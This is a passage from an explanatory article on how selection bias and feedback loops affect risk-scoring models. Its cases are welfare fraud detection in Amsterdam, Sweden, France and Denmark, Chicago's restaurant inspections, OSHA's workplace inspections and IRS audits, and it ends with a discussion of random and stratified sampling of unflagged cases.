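| Recall | 44% | 59% |

Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on which row of the table is used. Non-Dutch applicants with sound applications were far more likely to be flagged, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the second row. It reasoned that wrongful investigations do harm, so each group should bear the same share of them, and that the hit rate mostly measures the model's efficiency.

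The fifth row is odd because staff had flagged only about 7% of people under the manual process. Either the pool already contained many suspicious cases or the experts who judged them applied a loose standard.

The old manual process was also biased, but in a different direction, as it appeared to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. So the model did not simply copy its bias from earlier human decisions, which is the usual explanation for bias in such systems.

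Selective labels are another possible explanation. Suppose applications from both groups merited investigation equally often, but staff needed stronger grounds to investigate a non-Dutch applicant. Investigators would then find more problems per case among non-Dutch applicants. A model trained only on investigated cases would learn that features common among non-Dutch applicants predict problems, and it would flag more non-Dutch applicants because staff had been more lenient towards them. This would fit both findings, but nobody has tested whether it happened in Amsterdam.

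The city's remedy was to reweight the training data by nationality. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the rest it did the opposite. Suppose there are 100 cases in each group, and 47 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western ones merit investigation. The following weights make both groups look 53.5% risky:

| | Merited investigation | Did not |
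|---|---|---|
| Western | 47 cases × 1.14 = 53.5 | 53 cases × 0.88 = 46.5 |
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.89 = 53.5 | 40 cases × 1.16 = 46.5 |

Reweighting adds no new cases. It assumes that the groups should look alike, which is right only if the difference between them came from how staff chose the cases. Checking this would require a sample of applications chosen without regard to suspicion, which the training data doesn't provide.

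The correction seemed to work at first. The city had run the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked experts to re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. After reweighting, the two groups were wrongly flagged at nearly the same rate. Reweighting also widened the gap in hit rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others. But Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed the early results had vindicated the approach, the Pulitzer Center reported.

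From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on every incoming application. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found something was almost the same as under the old process. The model had failed to meet the city's own criteria, and Amsterdam shelved it in November 2023.

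The simplest explanation is that the city overcorrected, but this can't be the only cause. If incoming applications from the two groups were more alike than the past investigations had been, weights that balanced the old data would create the opposite bias in the new data. However, the city had corrected only one bias and made no adjustment for sex, and Lighthouse Reports found that most of the biases had reversed. Something else probably changed as well, perhaps the mix of applicants or the way staff judged them. The three-month pilot may also have been short enough for chance to affect the results.

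Smart Check therefore casts doubt on whether correcting a model can repair selected data, but does not settle the question. The correction held for one batch of applications and failed for the next. To find out why, the city could have run both versions of the model on the same incoming applications and had staff examine a random sample of them, including those that neither version flagged. The city also could not compare the pilot with the old process, because the model had completely replaced that process.

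The trouble with Smart Check came from selections made by people, not from a feedback loop, though it is sometimes grouped with feedback loops. Amsterdam stopped the project before training a second model on the first model's flags.

### Sweden's social insurance agency

Sweden comes closest to a proper test, because its social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, checked both model-chosen and randomly chosen cases. The cases were claims for a benefit that pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. Officials check a claim by asking the employer whether the parent was absent and asking the preschool or school whether the child was absent.

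Until 2013 the agency chose these checks at random. It then tried out a risk profile, found it much more accurate than random selection, and adopted it in 2014. Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018) records what happened to the random checks:

| Year | Claims checked at random | Claims checked because of the risk profile |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 93,150 | None |
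| 2014 | 44,504 | 9,965 |
| 2015 | 9,628 | 18,690 |
| 2016 | 4,496 | 6,615 |
| 2017 | 1,065 | 18,525 |

(The figures in the last column for 2014 to 2016 are partly estimates, and the one for 2017 includes some follow-up checks.)

The agency kept some random checks to estimate how common errors were and to adjust the risk profile later. An agency worried about feedback should do this, but this one cut the sample by 99% in four years.

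The agency's error rates don't prove that the model beat chance, because one rate counts people and the other counts claims. The agency found errors for 64% to 70% of the people whom the risk profile selected, and in 31% to 35% of randomly chosen claims from 2015 on. Until late 2016, officials who checked a selected person went through three months of their claims, about five on average. If a third of all claims are wrong and errors are independent, someone with five claims has an 87% chance of at least one error. Errors surely cluster in the same people, so the true figure for a random person would be lower.

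The sums of money are more helpful because the agency reports them per claim. In 2017, checks based on the risk profile stopped about 1,400 kronor in wrong payments per claim, almost three times the roughly 500 kronor stopped by random checks. Part of the model's advantage may come from selecting parents who claim for more days at a time.

In 2017 the risk profile selected about 7,500 of the 904,000 people who applied. Even if errors were twice as common among those selected as among all applicants, the profile found under 2% of the applicants with errors.

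**Who was flagged?** The agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports almost anything about the model. Its inspectorate, the ISF, had however received data on 6,129 people checked in 2017, of whom the model had chosen 5,082 and chance 1,047, and it released them. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* compares groups as follows:

| Group | Compared with | Chance of selection | Chance of selection if the claim was correct | Hit rate |
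|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median | Income above the median | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

These figures are much more informative than the DWP's because they include random cases. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. But the model selected women over 1.5 times as often as men, and its hit rate for women was only slightly lower. As a result, it found mistakes among female applicants at about 1.4 times the rate for male applicants. An agency with only the model's results would have concluded that women make more mistakes.

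The sample of 1,047 people, about 460 men and 590 women, is small but large enough to test whether women err 1.5 times as often as men. If a third of people make an error, a gap between the sexes of up to about 6 percentage points could go undetected in a sample of that size. A ratio of 1.5 would mean a gap of about 13 points, which would almost certainly have appeared in the sample.

The result is less stark for the other three groups. Flagged members of these groups had made mistakes somewhat more often than flagged members of the comparison groups, which a defender of the model could cite as justification. But the random sample shows that these groups also made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people who made mistakes. The model therefore missed more of the men, graduates and better-paid people whose claims were wrong.

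A single cut-off would also select more women if more of them were at very high risk, so none of this proves that the model applied a stricter standard to women. The agency has not released the scores needed to check this.

The ISF concluded from the same data that the model in its existing form did not treat people equally. The agency questioned the ISF's methods and told the journalists that a wrongful selection is not a disadvantage because a person always makes the final decision. But payments are on hold while that person investigates, and Lighthouse Reports' *Behind a veil of secrecy, the social security agency deploys discriminatory algorithms* (2024) describes parents left without money for basic essentials.

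The agency later designed a procedure to test for equal treatment. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the model's selections. A group fails if the second share is at least double or at most half the first, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which compares their share of all selections with their share of the correct ones and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points.

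Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps. University graduates were the only group to fail the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second, so the model would have been cleared for use.

The first step has the advantage of using a random sample, but its limits are so wide that the model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. If a group makes up half of all selections, the second step allows its hit rate and everyone else's to differ by a factor of almost 1.5. The second step can't protect small minorities from being wrongly flagged too often, because the share of a group that makes up less than 10% of selections can't fall by more than 10 points.

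The first risk profile probably did not create a feedback loop, because officials had tens of thousands of random checks a year to learn from when the agency developed it. A loop was more of a risk when the agency updated the profile in the spring of 2017, because recent random cases had become scarce. The agency refuses to say whether it trained its models on random samples. If it used whatever results it had, cases selected by the model would have far outnumbered random ones.

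When the risk profile led to a full investigation, investigators took some action in 93% of cases in 2016 and 58% in 2017. Changes in the agency's procedure explain this fall better than a feedback loop does, and the agency thinks they account for at least part of it. Until November 2016, a caseworker judged whether an error might be deliberate before sending the case on. Fixed criteria then replaced this judgement. Officials also began to check claims before payment, usually one at a time. The update itself probably made little difference, since the rate was 64% over the first eight months of the year and 60% in the four months after the update.

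The procedure also created a simpler feedback loop. If a check found an error but the case did not qualify for a full investigation, the agency monitored that parent's future claims. It made about 5,500 of these follow-up checks in 2017, which stopped about 800 kronor in payments per claim. This was more than random checks stopped, so the monitoring had some basis, but less than new selections by the risk profile stopped. Because the model selected women with errors more often than men with errors, the agency was also more likely to monitor those women's later claims. If the follow-up results went into later training data, they would add to the imbalance.

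The agency also used random checks to estimate fraud, but its rule for classifying fraud was questionable. In one sample, caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. They did not investigate intent, yet the agency classed every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications met this threshold. With a threshold of four days, just over 6% would have.

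Court results are also a reason for caution about the agency's claim that parents deliberately take 800 million kronor a year. Investigators looked into 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit in 2022 and reported 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures don't measure fraud either, since many true frauds never lead to a conviction, but they are far lower than the agency's claim would lead one to expect.

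The Swedish data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. Its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. The agency under inspection replied in September that it had stopped using the machine-learned profile just over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. IMY closed the case that November in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), without ruling on whether the profile had been lawful.

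The agency said it had suspended the profile to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that employers now send it data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. If employers report absences for everyone, the agency has labels that don't depend on a model's selections, though it would still miss parents who stayed home while their child was at preschool.

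The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that they seldom analyse the risk of ethnic discrimination in their own decisions. Staff were often unsure which methods data-protection law allows. The ISF's data from 2017 linked outcomes to foreign background without naming anybody, which suggests that a good deal of such analysis is possible.

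### France and Denmark

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, also scores claimants, and it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. The journalists obtained working code and model files from France, as they had from Rotterdam, but no investigation outcomes. From such evidence, researchers can tell which traits raise a score, but not whether people with those traits made errors more often or whether the fund's past selections shaped the model.

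A feedback loop is possible only if CNAF chose its training cases through an earlier model's flags rather than at random. An audit for bias should therefore start by checking how CNAF chose them.

In Denmark, a data-mining unit in the national benefits administration flags cases, and local authorities decide which to pursue. Copenhagen pursued only 13% of the cases the unit flagged, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

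The low figure may mean that Copenhagen's staff thought most of the flags were poor, in which case they protected many people from pointless investigations, or that they lacked the time to investigate more. Either way, the labels cover only people selected by both the model and the staff. If, for example, the unit flags 1,000 people, Copenhagen investigates 130 of them, and 65 turn out to have broken the rules, the hit rate among those investigated is 50%. Among everyone flagged, it could be anywhere from 6.5% to 93.5%, because nobody knows how many of the other 870 broke the rules. If the unit retrained its models on the 130, they would partly learn which cases Copenhagen officials find worth pursuing.

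Amnesty International criticised the Danish system in November 2024 as mass surveillance that risked discrimination against people with disabilities, migrants, refugees and racialised groups, Computer Weekly reported. This criticism does not depend on whether the system creates a feedback loop. To determine whether it does, researchers would need to know where the training cases came from, and would need results for the 87% of flagged cases that Copenhagen did not pursue and for a sample of people whom the models never flagged.

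## Targeted inspections and tax audits

Agencies that inspect businesses or audit taxpayers face the same problem as benefits agencies, but some of them have data that benefits agencies rarely do. Chicago inspects every restaurant eventually, regardless of its score. The US workplace safety regulator has assigned some inspections at random, and the IRS audits a random sample of tax returns.

### Restaurant inspections in Chicago

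Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. Most establishments get an unannounced visit twice a year, and those the city considers low-risk get one every year or two. In 2015 the health department began using a model to decide which establishments to visit first. The model affects only the order of visits, and the official who draws up the schedule also considers other factors.

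The city published its code and data, so outsiders could check the work. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes the training data as 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. The label records whether the inspector cited at least one critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature, which happened in 14.1% of cases. The features include past violations, time since the last visit, the weather, nearby burglaries and the inspector. The developers left out inspections that followed a complaint, because complaints can be biased.

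The city tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014. Inspectors had made them in the usual order and found critical violations at 258 establishments, 141 of them (55%) in the first month. The developers then reordered the same inspections by score. In the new order, 178 of the 258 (69%) would have come in the first half, and violations would have been found about seven and a half days earlier on average.

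The gain comes from a simulation, which assumes that an inspector who cited a restaurant in late October would also have cited it in early September. Kannan and colleagues question this assumption because violations involving food temperature are more common in summer. They also examined inspections after the model was in use, reasoning that if it caught problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should find fewer violations. Hit rates instead rose in both routine and complaint inspections. City staff thought the cause might be changes they had made after feedback from the state health department. The results from actual use therefore neither confirm the gain nor rule it out.

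### How an inspector's strictness enters the labels

The city put inspectors into six groups named after colours to protect their identities. The groups' hit rates differ greatly. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each group multiplies the odds of a critical violation in the model.

| Inspector group | Hit rate in the training data | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.6% | × 4.7 |
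| Blue | 26.5% | × 2.6 |
| Orange | 13.6% | × 1.2 |
| Green | 9.5% | × 0.8 |
| Yellow | 5.8% | × 0.5 |
| Brown | 2.4% | × 0.3 |

A restaurant with a purple inspector has about 17 times the odds of an otherwise identical restaurant with a brown inspector. By contrast, a critical or serious violation at the last visit multiplies the odds by at most about 1.5.

Most of the difference between purple and brown inspectors comes from the inspectors themselves rather than from purple inspectors visiting worse restaurants. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined restaurants that inspectors from more than one group had visited. At these, purple inspectors still cited critical violations in 40% of visits and brown inspectors in 2.5%. When a purple inspector followed a brown one to the same restaurant, cases where only the purple inspector found a violation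 were far more common than cases where only the brown one did.

Strictness gets into the labels by multiplication. If inspectors never cite a restaurant wrongly,

recorded violation rate = share of restaurants with a violation × share of those that the inspector cites

Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 restaurants, and 50 in each set have a critical violation. One inspector cites 40 and the other cites 3. A model trained on these records estimates the risk at 40% for the first set and 3% for the second, though the two sets are equally unsafe. Inspectors may cite few violations for reasons other than carelessness. Singh and colleagues point out that inspectors have discretion, and some prefer to teach owners and help them fix a problem on the spot.

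Kannan and colleagues say the feature describes the inspector who made the previous visit, while Singh and colleagues say it describes the one who makes the visit being scored. The city's own list of predictors includes "Inspector assigned", which supports the second reading. On the first reading, a restaurant that passed its last inspection could get a high score because a strict inspector carried it out. On the second, the score is partly a prediction about the inspector. The owner has no control over the feature in either case.

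The feature also makes the simulated gain hard to interpret, because the simulation changed the dates of inspections but not who carried them out. Suppose a strict inspector cites 40% of restaurants and a lenient one cites 5%, and each makes ten visits a month for two months. In the usual order, half of the nine expected citations come in the first month. A model that uses only the inspectors' names would schedule all 20 of the strict inspector's visits first, so eight of the nine citations would come in the first month. To achieve this apparent gain in practice, the strict inspector would have to do twice the normal work in the first month and none in the second.

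Something like this happened in the city's test, where the model put all 99 restaurants linked to purple inspectors among the first 234 visits. Singh and colleagues warn that efficiency gains estimated without accounting for such constraints "may be illusory". Some of the gain may still be real, since the model also uses information about the restaurants.

### Differences between districts

Inspectors tend to work in particular parts of the city. Purple inspectors made 98% of their visits in three of Chicago's nine regions, all in the centre or north. Singh and colleagues simulated the model's schedule over 16 periods of 60 days. Under the usual schedule, inspectors found critical violations at about the same time in every region. Under the model's schedule, they found violations earlier than average in four regions and later in five, including two where the delay was at least ten days. The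 researchers found only small differences by race and income, but they had to assume that restaurants serve the people who live nearby.

Retraining the model without the inspector feature reduced the gaps between inspector groups but did not clearly help the regions. Inspectors' strictness still affected the labels, and the model could partly infer it from other features, as a fraud model can infer nationality.

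Singh and colleagues got better results from a simpler remedy, which kept the original model but used it only to sort each inspector group's own list of visits. Detection times became much more equal across groups and regions, and each group made its usual number of visits a day. On average, violations were found later than under the city's simulated schedule, though that schedule was probably impossible to carry out.

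### Customer reviews and complaints

Several American cities have tried to find unsafe restaurants through social media posts and online reviews, because customers visit restaurants all the time, including ones that an inspector won't see for months. But customers' reports are also a kind of label, and *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) shows that they can carry bias into inspections.

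The researchers' summary in Food Safety News (2019) describes matching more than 77,000 health inspections in New York with calls reporting food poisoning, and more than 13,000 inspections in the Seattle area with 152,000 Yelp reviews. Customers were more likely to complain about Asian restaurants than about other restaurants with the same inspection score.

The comparison relies on inspectors scoring all restaurants alike, which the Chicago data give some reason to doubt. If inspectors were harsher on Asian restaurants, these would be cleaner than other restaurants with the same scores, and the complaints would be even less fair. If inspectors were more lenient towards them, some of the extra complaints could be justified. Altenburger and Ho think it unlikely that customers are better judges than inspectors. Customers see the dining room, while most of the danger is in the kitchen, and people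 tend to blame their last meal for an illness that usually takes days to develop.

One proposed correction includes the contested feature, such as whether a restaurant is Asian, when training the model, so that the model does not attribute that feature's effect to other features. The model then scores every restaurant as if it had the same value for the contested feature. Altenburger and Ho found that this may not work well when the groups also differ in other ways, because the model has to extrapolate to combinations of features that were rare in its training data. Singh and colleagues tried a similar correction in Chicago, switching off the inspector feature when scoring, but the inspections by the purple group of inspectors still came earliest.

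Customer data can still be informative. Chicago also tried FINDER, a system that looked for signs of food poisoning in Google users' searches and locations. Kannan and colleagues report that 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found a critical violation, compared with 22.7% of routine ones. But it prompted only 132 inspections, about 69 of which found a critical violation. Over the same months, about 2,150 of the 9,495 routine inspections found one. FINDER also provides little information about restaurants whose customers don't use Google, and Altenburger and Ho worry that such tools could shift inspections towards wealthier areas.

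### Workplace safety: predicting risk or benefit

Restaurant inspections are supposed to prevent illness, which a hit rate does not measure. Kannan and colleagues note that a rising hit rate could even be a sign of failure, because restaurants may be getting worse. To choose inspections by how much good they do, an agency has to know what would have happened without them.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, with state agencies, can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist (2024), an economics blog. One OSHA programme targeted dangerous workplaces and chose some of them for inspection by lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lottery to measure the effect of inspections. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious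 injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

The benefit of inspecting a workplace with features *X* is

benefit = expected injuries without an inspection, given *X* − expected injuries with one, given *X*

An ordinary risk model estimates only how many injuries a factory would have without an inspection, not what share of them an inspection would prevent. Suppose one factory would have 40 serious injuries over five years, and an inspection would prevent 5% of them. Another would have 20, and an inspection would prevent 20%. Inspecting the second factory would prevent four injuries and inspecting the first only two, even though the first is twice as dangerous. The first might rely on old machinery that the owner can't quickly replace, while the second might have ignored a safety rule that is cheap to follow.

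Nobody can observe the same factory with and without an inspection. Random assignment makes the inspected and uninspected workplaces alike on average, so the difference in their injuries is due to the inspections. When officials instead choose the most dangerous workplaces, the inspected ones may have more injuries afterwards than the others, even if every inspection helped.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved with other rules for choosing workplaces. Sending inspectors where the expected benefit was highest could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. Sending them where the most injuries were expected would have prevented nearly as many. The distinction between risk and benefit is important in principle, but it made little difference here because the most dangerous workplaces were mostly also the ones where an inspection helped a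 lot.

That result may not hold for benefits or tax. All the workplaces in the lottery were already on a list of dangerous ones, and a 9% reduction prevents more injuries where there are more to prevent. A benefits check on an honest claimant prevents nothing, however risky the claimant looked. Unlike benefit errors, injuries also come to light whether or not an inspector visits, so OSHA can learn about workplaces it doesn't inspect.

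### The IRS's random audits

A tax error usually stays hidden unless someone audits the return. The IRS therefore runs the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of individual returns. The IRS samples some kinds of return more heavily than others, so analysts weight the results to represent all taxpayers.

These research audits are much more thorough than the operational audits the IRS uses to enforce the law. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes them as close to a line-by-line examination. Most operational audits are done by post and cover only a few items, which the IRS generally disallows if the taxpayer does not reply in time. For tax year 2014, the IRS carried out about 780,000 operational audits, on 0.53% of returns. It does roughly 14,000 research audits a year, and their cost is one reason Henderson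 and colleagues designed an algorithm to choose audits and estimate unpaid tax at the same time.

Research audits can miss errors too, especially in the returns of very rich people, who have more ways to hide income. This matters less for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants whom Elzayn and colleagues mainly studied. The credit goes to working people on low and middle incomes, and in 2014 it paid up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children.

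### How much more often the IRS audits Black taxpayers

The IRS does not record race. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from three clues, namely first name, surname and neighbourhood. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to

P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black) × P(Black)

The formula treats the clues as independent among people of the same race. That is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near one another, but the estimates were fairly accurate when the researchers checked them against voter records from North Carolina, where many voters state their race.

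They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. In the first, a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black and compares the two ends of the line, which gives a gap of 1.34 points.

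The first method understates the gap if Black taxpayers are audited more often than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second overstates it if, within each race, people with higher probabilities are audited more often for some other reason, such as lower income. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two figures, with the IRS auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

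Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in the study's preferred calculation. About 70% comes from unequal audit rates among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Other reasonable methods put the 70% figure anywhere from 32% to 83%.

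### What the random audits revealed

An obvious explanation would be that Black claimants make more or larger errors. Operational audits can't settle this, because the IRS chose whom to audit. With random audits, the researchers could calculate the audit rate for people of each race whose errors were of a similar size:

audit rate for errors of a given size = overall audit rate × (share of audited returns with such errors ÷ share of all returns with such errors)

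Suppose the IRS audits 3% of the returns in a group. If 20% of the audited returns and 10% of all returns in the group have large errors, the audit rate for returns with large errors is 3% × (20% ÷ 10%) = 6%. The 10% figure can come only from the random audits.

Black claimants tended to have larger errors, but at every size of error, including none, the IRS audited them more often than other claimants. Differences in error size therefore can't fully explain the gap in audit rates. The IRS is also unlikely to have treated identical returns differently by race, because selection of EITC returns is largely automatic and race is not one of the inputs.

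### Credits wrongly claimed or total tax owed

Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the gap to what the IRS was trying to find. Its main selection system for these returns, the Dependent Database, looks for credits claimed by people who aren't entitled to them. The agency could instead look for the largest total underpayment, whether from credits or undeclared income.

The researchers used the random audits to simulate selecting returns under both targets, keeping the share of EITC returns audited at 1.45%. For each target, they ranked returns first by the actual error, which no agency can know in advance, and then by a model's prediction.

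| How the IRS selects EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Credits wrongly claimed, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Credits wrongly claimed, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total underpayment, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

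Changing the target reverses the gap because Black claimants and others tend to make different kinds of error. Auditors disallowed at least one child or other dependant on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others' (by the first method of estimating race), an error that can make a credit invalid. The rules on dependants are hard to follow for families in which the parents are unmarried or a child moves between homes. The largest underpayments come mostly from people with business income who declare so little of it that they seem poor enough for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Underpayments from hidden income can exceed the maximum credit, which is the most that a wrongly claimed credit can cost.

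The table also separates the effect of the choice of target from the effect of prediction errors. Selecting returns with perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits would leave a gap of about 1.1 points, but selecting them by predicted wrongly claimed credits leaves a gap of about 1.75 points, close to actual practice. One possible cause of the larger gap is missing data on fathers. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details are missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% for others.

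This disparity can arise without a feedback loop. The researchers trained their models on the random audits, so no earlier model had chosen the training cases, yet the models designed to find wrongly claimed credits still selected Black claimants far more often. Training on random audits corrects for who was examined in the past, but an agency must still decide which errors it should pursue.

The IRS has practical reasons to look for credit errors. It can audit a typical EITC return by post for about $23, while one with substantial business income costs about $370. Targeting total underpayment instead would raise the share of such returns among the audits from 3% to 93% and the cost per audit roughly tenfold. But the predicted underpayment per audited return would rise by about $4,200, far more than the extra cost of about $310. The IRS might have to do fewer audits at first, because training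 specialist staff takes time. Congress also treats improper credit payments as a priority, although Elzayn and colleagues point out that it does not require the IRS to put them ahead of other errors.

### When a missing reply counts as a hit

A feedback loop could still arise elsewhere in the system. The Dependent Database used a scoring model that looked for patterns in past audits, and the IRS also uses past results to plan audits. GAO found that these results count an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer never replied. Each year from 2017 to 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits the database selected ended this way.

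Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error confirmed | 50 | 25 |
| No reply | 30 | 60 |
| Return correct | 20 | 15 |
| No-change rate, all audits | 20% | 15% |
| No-change rate, people who replied | 29% | 38% |

Among people who replied, a larger share of group B's returns were correct, but group B looks like the better target because fewer of its audits overall end in no change. An agency that relied on the overall no-change rate would send more audits to group B, get more unanswered letters, and treat them as confirmation that group B was the better target.

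GAO presented this as a risk but did not show that it had happened. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so the risk is greater for them. Officials responded that past research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who don't reply, and that counting missing replies as errors overstates error to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. If they are right, the loop would do less harm. The IRS agreed to calculate the no-change rate with and without cases where the taxpayer did not reply. A new scoring model replaced the old one in 2024. In an earlier pilot, the new model had a lower no-change rate but also selected many people who did not reply or could not document their claims.

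### What the IRS changed in 2023 and 2024

Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman in May 2023 that the findings were deeply concerning. That September, the IRS (2023) said its own research had broadly confirmed them. It promised to substantially cut postal audits focused on the EITC and some other credits in the next fiscal year. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting EITC returns.

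Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 Werfel was saying the agency had "dramatically" reduced these audits and changed the selection criteria. A letter that September from a Treasury Department (2024) subcommittee says the IRS had also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from the pool and now adjusted the number during the year to pick the most productive ones. The pool changes during the year because early filers differ from late filers.

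Cutting the number of audits has a different effect from changing how the IRS selects them. Suppose the IRS had halved its EITC audits in 2014 without changing who got them. On the lower estimates, the overall audit rate would have fallen from 1.24% to about 0.75% for Black taxpayers and from 0.43% to about 0.34% for others. The gap would have halved, and Black taxpayers would have been about 2.2 times as likely as others to be audited, down from 2.9. Among EITC claimants, however, the ratio would not have changed. Lowering that ratio depends on the changes to the scores and the selection rules.

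### When every site gets a visit

If Chicago's model underestimates a restaurant's risk, an inspector still visits later in the same cycle, and the results are available for the next model. In the earlier example, the agency underestimated group B and stopped checking it, so the mistake lasted because no new results came in. Kannan and colleagues say Chicago's approach lowers the risk of a feedback loop. A mistake mostly delays an inspection by some weeks, though that delay can still make diners ill.

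Inspectors don't see the scores, but Kannan and colleagues suggest that an inspector who notices a restaurant near the top of the schedule may guess why and be stricter. A strict inspector's citation also raises the restaurant's score for the next cycle. Visiting every restaurant doesn't make strict and lenient inspectors' labels comparable. To make them comparable, the city could rotate inspectors at random, so that each group of restaurants gets a similar mix of strict and lenient inspectors.

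Taxpayers have no such guarantee. If a person's return gets a low score every year, the IRS would discover an error in it mainly through a random audit, and the chance of one is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Most benefit claimants are in a similar position once their payments have started.

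## How agencies can learn about unflagged cases

The simplest way for an agency to learn what its model misses is to check a random sample of unflagged claims. This requires very few assumptions, because random selection doesn't depend on anything about a claim, including facts that nobody recorded. Other methods find more wrong claims or need no new checks, but they depend on assumptions that random sampling avoids.

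### Random checks

In the 100,000-claim example, suppose the agency picks 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged claims at random and finds that 17 are wrong. That is 1.7%, so about 1,680 of the unflagged claims are probably wrong. The model flagged 300 wrong claims, so its estimated recall is 300 ÷ 1,980, or about 15%.

Another 1,000 claims might have included 12 wrong ones, or 23. The usual margin of error is

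margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share found to be wrong and *n* is the number of claims checked. Here the margin is 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.9% to 2.5% for the share of unflagged claims that are wrong. Between 890 and 2,480 claims would then be wrong, and recall would be between 11% and 25%. (With so few finds the formula is a little rough. An exact calculation gives 10% to 23%.)

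If the share stays at 1.7%, the interval narrows like this:

| Random checks | Wrong claims found | 95% interval for recall | Cost at £310 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 11% to 25% | £310,000 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 12% to 21% | £620,000 |
| 4,000 | 68 | 13% to 19% | £1.24 million |
| 10,000 | 170 | 13% to 17% | £3.1 million |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks, so the first 1,000 are by far the most valuable. Before making them, the agency could say only that recall was between 0.3% and 100%. Even finding no wrong claims in 1,000 checks would be useful, because the true rate of wrong claims would then be very unlikely to be above 0.3%. That would mean the model had missed at most about 300 claims and its recall was at least 50%.

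A sample of this size can also reveal a large difference between groups. In the earlier example with equal hit rates, the model missed 150 wrong claims in group A and 1,550 in group B. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 2 of them from group A and 16 from group B, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If the model had instead missed 700 and 1,000, the sample would include about 7 and 10, which are too close to show whether the groups really differed.

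### Unequal chances and weights

The agency can find more errors with the same number of checks if it samples riskier claims more heavily. This is called stratified sampling. In the earlier table of score bands, the model gave 19,000 of the unflagged claims a middle score and 80,000 a low one. Suppose the agency checks 500 from each band:

| Score | Claims | Chance of a check | Found wrong | Each find counts as | Estimated wrong claims |
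|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 19,000 | 1 in 38 | 29 | 38 | 1,102 |
| Low | 80,000 | 1 in 160 | 4 | 160 | 640 |

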